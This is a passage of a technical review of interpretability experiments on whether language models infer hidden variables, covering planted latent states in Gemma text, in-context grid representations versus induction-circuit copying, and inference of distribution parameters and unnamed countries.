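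Even if the proof is correct, language models may not infer every latent variable, because training favours inferring one only to the extent that it reduces the loss. In Mess3, the hidden state is the only latent variable, and a single symbol gives 0.57 nats of information about it under a uniform prior. Text has many latent variables, such as topic, mood and grammatical role, and most of them only slightly change the probability of the next word. A network with limited capacity might track a few, ignore others and replace the rest with word counts that work nearly as well. Researchers also don't know what the variables are, so they cannot compute a posterior to check the network against.

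### A latent variable planted in ordinary text

Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea got around this last problem by adding a known latent variable to otherwise natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, the language model Gemma-2-2B writes documents while Jerpelea pushes its activations along one of eight directions. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Jerpelea chose eight that are nearly perpendicular, do not occur together in ordinary text and affect which words the model writes. Jerpelea pushes the activations at layers 12 to 23 because later layers undid a push at a single layer.

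The latent variable is the direction currently in use, and its eight states form a ring. At each token, the state stays the same with probability 0.95 or moves to one of its two neighbours, with probability 0.025 each, so a state lasts 20 tokens on average. The corpus has 400,000 documents of 256 tokens.

Jerpelea rebuilt the model's record of the earlier text at every token, without the push, so each new token depends only on the visible text and the current state. This makes the exact posterior computable. An observer with the same model can run it on the text once for each direction to get the next token's probability under each state. The forward algorithm then gives the posterior, as for Mess3, except that the emission probabilities change from position to position.

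Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter student transformer on the text alone. Jerpelea also trained two control networks, one on text written without any push and the other on text with the same eight directions and the same 0.95, but in which the state jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. To predict the ideal observer's posterior, Jerpelea fitted a ridge probe on 4,000 new documents from the ring corpus and tested it on 1,000 more.

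| | R² for the posterior | Accuracy of the top guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 0.762 |
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Control with uniform jumps | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random guessing | 0 | 0.125 |

The student's top guess was correct about three quarters as often as the ideal observer's, although only the observer had access to the teacher model. The control trained on ordinary text had a low R², so the probe was not simply recovering the posterior from the words alone.

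Only the gap between 0.49 and 0.41 can reflect knowledge of the ring. That knowledge matters most just after the state changes. Before a move from state 2 to state 3, an observer who knows the ring gives that move a probability of 0.025, while one who expects uniform jumps gives it 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The first observer therefore starts with odds 3.5 times as high, an advantage of 1.25 nats. Jerpelea estimates that each token supplies 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so the advantage equals the evidence from 12 to 25 tokens, about the length of a typical state.

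To test whether this explains the gap, Jerpelea looked at the first dwell of each document, the stretch before the state first changes. No earlier state constrains the current one there, so knowing the ring hardly helps even the ideal observer. On these tokens, the student and the uniform-jump control had the same probe scores. Belief tracking predicts this, but first dwells come at the start of documents, where any other advantage that grows with context would also disappear.

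### How short-term memory can draw a ring

To test whether the student arranges the eight states themselves in a ring, Jerpelea also averaged the activations over all tokens in each state and plotted the eight averages along their two directions of greatest variation. In layers 9 to 11, the averages formed a ring in the correct order.

Jerpelea calls this result a trap. For a few tokens after a change, the activations may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. Each state's average then includes a little of both neighbours, which can be enough to produce the ring. Suppose the eight states have unrelated codes of equal size. Their averages vary equally in seven directions, and a plot of any two shows no order. If the traces add a fraction ε of the mean of the two neighbours' codes to each average, a pattern that repeats k times around the ring is multiplied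 by 1 + ε cos(45° × k). With ε = 0.2, the pattern that goes round once is multiplied by 1.14 and the others by 1.00, 0.86 and 0.80. The averages then vary most in the pattern that forms the ring, even if the network has learned nothing about how the states follow one another.

When Jerpelea used only first dwells, which no earlier state can influence, the ring vanished from the two main directions. A search for any plane in which the averages formed a circle in the right order still found one. At layer 11, this plane explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than the same fit explained for any other of the 2,520 possible orderings. For both controls, the true order ranked near the middle. The ranking is better evidence than the 38% itself, which is only modestly above the 2/7, or 29%, that eight unrelated averages would give for any order.

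The remaining ring could also be the student's belief rather than a separate arrangement of the states. An ideal observer always assigns some probability to a recent move to a neighbouring state, so its average beliefs for adjacent states overlap. Either way, the student has learned which states follow which.

The experiment answers part of the sceptic's objection. The student tracked the planted variable to some extent, even though the variable supplies about a tenth as much evidence per token as Mess3 does and is mixed in with everything else that varies in Gemma's text. But Jerpelea set the strength of the push to make the signal strong enough, and the variable still has a handful of states and a simple rule for changing between them. Jerpelea concedes that imposing a latent variable does not remove the main limitation of the earlier toy experiments. The study also includes no interventions,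 though its design would allow a precise one. A researcher could shift the student's encoded belief to another state and compare the student's predictions with what Gemma writes when pushed in that direction.

### Words that rearrange into a grid

Other researchers keep the pretrained language model and make only the prompt synthetic. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They generated a random walk between adjacent cells and gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited. The latent variable is the arrangement of the words, which the model could not have learned in training because the researchers made it up.

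With about a thousand words of context, the model gives roughly 90% of its probability to words adjacent to the current one on the grid. Park and colleagues also averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences, and in the later layers a plot of the 16 averages looked like the grid. They measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the averages of adjacent words. This energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this lets it predict well.

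Existing meanings remained when the researchers placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual weekly circle still occupied the two main directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

Park and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that the model looks up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. If the prompt has l words drawn from a set of n, the chance that a given word has already appeared is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ. With n = 25, this is 0.98 after 100 words. The model's accuracy rose slowly and then faster, unlike this curve or a similar one for words that have appeared twice. This rules out flawless copying, but a model that copies unreliably and improves as pairs recur could still have produced the observed curve.

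Park and colleagues also intervened on the model by moving the last word's activation along the two main directions to the position of a different word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit. When they used three directions, this rose to 68%. They describe these directions' causal role as real but incomplete.

### Copying as an explanation

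*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that copying explains both the predictions and the grid. An induction circuit, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), combines two kinds of attention head. As in the circuit that small networks learned for Markov chains, a previous-token head copies each word into the next position. An induction head then finds what followed earlier occurrences of the current word and makes it more probable. In a random walk, consecutive words are always neighbours, so every word copied this way is a valid prediction.

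To test this, Arditi switched off selected heads in the same model. Jack Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment and also removed the three directions that contained most of the grid. The table gives the total probability the model assigned to valid next words. Random guessing among the 16 words would score 0.19.

| Removed from the model | Arditi | Ransome |
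|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.894 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | – |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Three random directions | – | 0.897 |
| Three grid directions | – | 0.695 |
| Grid directions and 32 previous-token heads | – | 0.20 |

The model clearly depends on both induction heads and previous-token heads, but the grid in the plots depends only on the previous-token heads. It remained after the removal of the top 32 induction heads but not after the removal of the top 32 previous-token heads. Arditi attributes the grid to the same kind of leakage that could have produced Jerpelea's ring. A previous-token head adds a trace of the preceding word, which is always a neighbour, so over many occurrences each word's average activation includes a little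 of all its neighbours. When Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each one the mean of its neighbours' vectors, a single such step produced a clear grid. Individual activations also fit this explanation, since the activation for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

Two things remain unexplained. The grid appears only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Real heads also apply a map that discards some of the information they copy, whereas the toy calculation adds the neighbours' vectors unchanged.

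Ransome's results count against the idea that the grid is a pure by-product, because removing its three directions reduced the model's performance by 20 percentage points, and this loss added to the loss from removing heads. But these directions also help to distinguish the 16 words, and an induction circuit must recognise both the current word and the previous one. Removing them could therefore impair copying even if the model never uses the grid as a map. Park and colleagues' intervention has a similar problem, since moving the activation for "apple" to the position of "code" may simply make the model treat the current word as "code" and copy what followed "code" earlier.

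To establish their account, Park and colleagues would need to show that the model makes correct predictions that copying cannot produce. They would also need an edit that changes a word's place in the grid without changing which word the model represents. Arditi would need to erase the grid from the activations while leaving the current and previous words readable, and show that accuracy stays near 0.90. Arditi would also need to show that the computations of the model's actual attention heads explain why the grid appears late.

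### Predictions beyond copying

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) provides some of the evidence that Park and colleagues need. In its tests, the walk takes place on a hidden 4 × 4 grid, and each cell emits one of its four words at random. In a given prompt, a word may be followed by only two of an adjacent cell's four words. A circuit that looks up exact pairs cannot predict the other two, yet in long prompts the model favoured them over words from non-adjacent cells. The model must therefore have treated words from the same cell as somewhat interchangeable.

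Leakage between neighbours may make this possible. Two words from the same cell have the same neighbours, so mixing gives them similar codes. If induction heads match words by similarity, the model could then copy what followed one word when it encounters the other. In that case, the geometry would have begun as a side effect of copying and later become part of the mechanism. Switching off the previous-token heads in this task would be a good test of this explanation.

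Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that Llama-3.1-8B both infers the graph and copies. They interleaved walks on a grid with walks on a ring made of the same 16 words. When each graph supplied half of the text, both graphs appeared in the activations, in perpendicular planes. They then inserted the activation from the last position of a grid prompt into a ring prompt. At layer 30 of 32, this moved the model's preference 98.7% of the way to the grid. Even grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt became more probable.

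That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transplanted activation may have contained an answer that induction heads had already copied. The grid prompt was 1,400 words long, enough to make each possible move about 29 times. As on Mess3, replacing a whole activation so close to the output mostly transfers the output. A more informative edit added five times the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activations on ring prompts. This moved the preference 45% of the way (9% without the multiplication), while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. This suggests that the model encodes which graph generated the prompt, although the edit had much less effect on connections that had not appeared in the prompt.

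Language models can represent the grid but struggle to use that representation, which Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call largely inert. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, they gave four open-weight models a random walk, then several examples of a rule such as "move two cells down", and asked them to apply the rule to a new word. The best results were around 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid. Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, exceeding 75% for some models, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Even predicting the next word became harder when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, although the grid was just as visible in the activations.

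They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two 2025 model families that write out their reasoning before answering. These did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports more success with prompts that contain several complete examples, each with its own walk. Its task is to name words two steps away, because a model can solve the one-step version by copying an adjacent word. Lepori and colleagues had also added solved examples, without much improvement, so the outcome may depend on how the prompt presents them.

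### Numbers from a normal distribution

Sarfati and colleagues used a simpler latent variable. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B with a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation the model had to infer. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched the true distribution. The activations traced a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and a second curve, perpendicular to the first, as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

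A linear probe distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. The activations came from the commas that precede each number, and a comma itself carries no information about the mean. The first layer's attention must therefore have already collected information from the numbers, much as first-layer attention averages moves in the grid-walk networks.

These curves are weak evidence that the model encodes a posterior. When the numbers have a standard deviation of 100, the posterior over their mean has a standard deviation of only about 10 after 100 numbers. So the curves show which mean and spread the model has inferred, but not whether it represents uncertainty about them. A model that tracked only a running average and a running measure of spread would produce curves that look the same, just as a single best guess could explain the rectangle probe results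 after 20 points.

A sudden change in the data is a more revealing test. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers drawn with a mean of 300, then switched the mean to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. After 100 new numbers, an observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one distribution would predict a mean of 336. The model's predicted mean moved to 700 much faster. Its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues interpret the wide spread as uncertainty about what the data represent.

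A running average that gives old numbers less and less weight could produce the same pattern. When the old numbers have only 5% of the weight, the average is 680, a fifth of a standard deviation from the new mean, but the standard deviation of the weighted numbers is still 133 instead of 100. The spread therefore takes longer to settle than the mean, even if the network doesn't represent uncertainty about the switch.

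Interventions showed that the model uses the curved arrangement. When the researchers moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions at the halfway point had the right mean but were much too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. A probe trained on two neighbouring means worked only near those means. A single linear direction would therefore describe the model's encoding of the mean poorly, even though separate probes could read the mean almost perfectly.

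### A country that the prompt never names

Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied a latent variable that a model has already learned in training. A typical prompt is "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the correct continuation is Ottawa. The prompt never mentions a country, but the model could first infer that Oshawa is in Canada and then recall the capital. Gemma-2-27B answered such questions with high accuracy after 20 examples.

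The researchers suspected that a pair of attention heads in layer 24 identified the country. They took the heads' output from a prompt asking for the telephone code of a university's country and inserted it into a prompt asking for the capital of a city's country. If this output encodes the country, the model should name the capital of the university's country, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. That capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and was among its top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the edit, that capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

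This is stronger evidence than the late edits in the grid experiments, because the first prompt called for a telephone code, so the heads could not have passed on a finished answer. The model inferred an unnamed quantity, and a later step used it. But the same edit had little effect when the prompt contained only two examples.

The result is less informative about posteriors because each city or university belongs to one country, so the model has to recall a fact rather than weigh accumulating evidence. The experiment does not test whether the heads would carry graded probabilities if the country were uncertain. For continuous latent variables, such as an unknown number added to each input, Hong and colleagues used two-layer networks trained from scratch rather than pretrained models.

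### From small networks to large ones

Most of the synthetic experiments use networks thousands of times smaller than a language model. Hong and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B and the 27B model had similar sets of heads for identifying the country, but in the smaller model the heads' effects were weaker and noisier, and the answers were much less accurate. Results from a small model can therefore understate how clearly a larger one represents a latent variable, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

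Farrugia-Roberts measured a trend on Mess3 in how accurately a probe could read the beliefs as training continued. Every network had about 142,000 parameters, so the study leaves the effect of network size to future work. It tracked only the probe's accuracy, so it does not show whether the underlying mechanism changed.

The probe's error fell for roughly the first 30 million steps but rose again in the run of 100 million steps. Extending the early trend would have wrongly predicted an ever closer match to the exact posterior.

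Farrugia-Roberts's explanation is that the network settles on a slightly different encoding, and a small example shows how this produces the pattern. Suppose the encoding moves along a line toward a final position 0.01 beyond the exact posterior. The squared error is 0.01 when the encoding is 0.11 from its final position, 0.0001 when it is 0.02 away, zero when it is 0.01 away, and 0.0001 again when it arrives. The error falls and then rises, even though the encoding keeps moving toward its final position. Farrugia-Roberts worked this out after seeing the error rise and correctly predicted that it would level off, although a simple version of the model did not fit the measured values.

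A larger network might have room for a more exact encoding, as Farrugia-Roberts suggests, and would then approximate the posterior more closely. Size can also change which posterior a network approximates. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, making the smaller network wider or deeper raised the number of training tasks at which it stopped relying on its list of those tasks. If the number of tasks fell between the two networks' thresholds, the smaller network would generalise while the larger one would still rely on its list.
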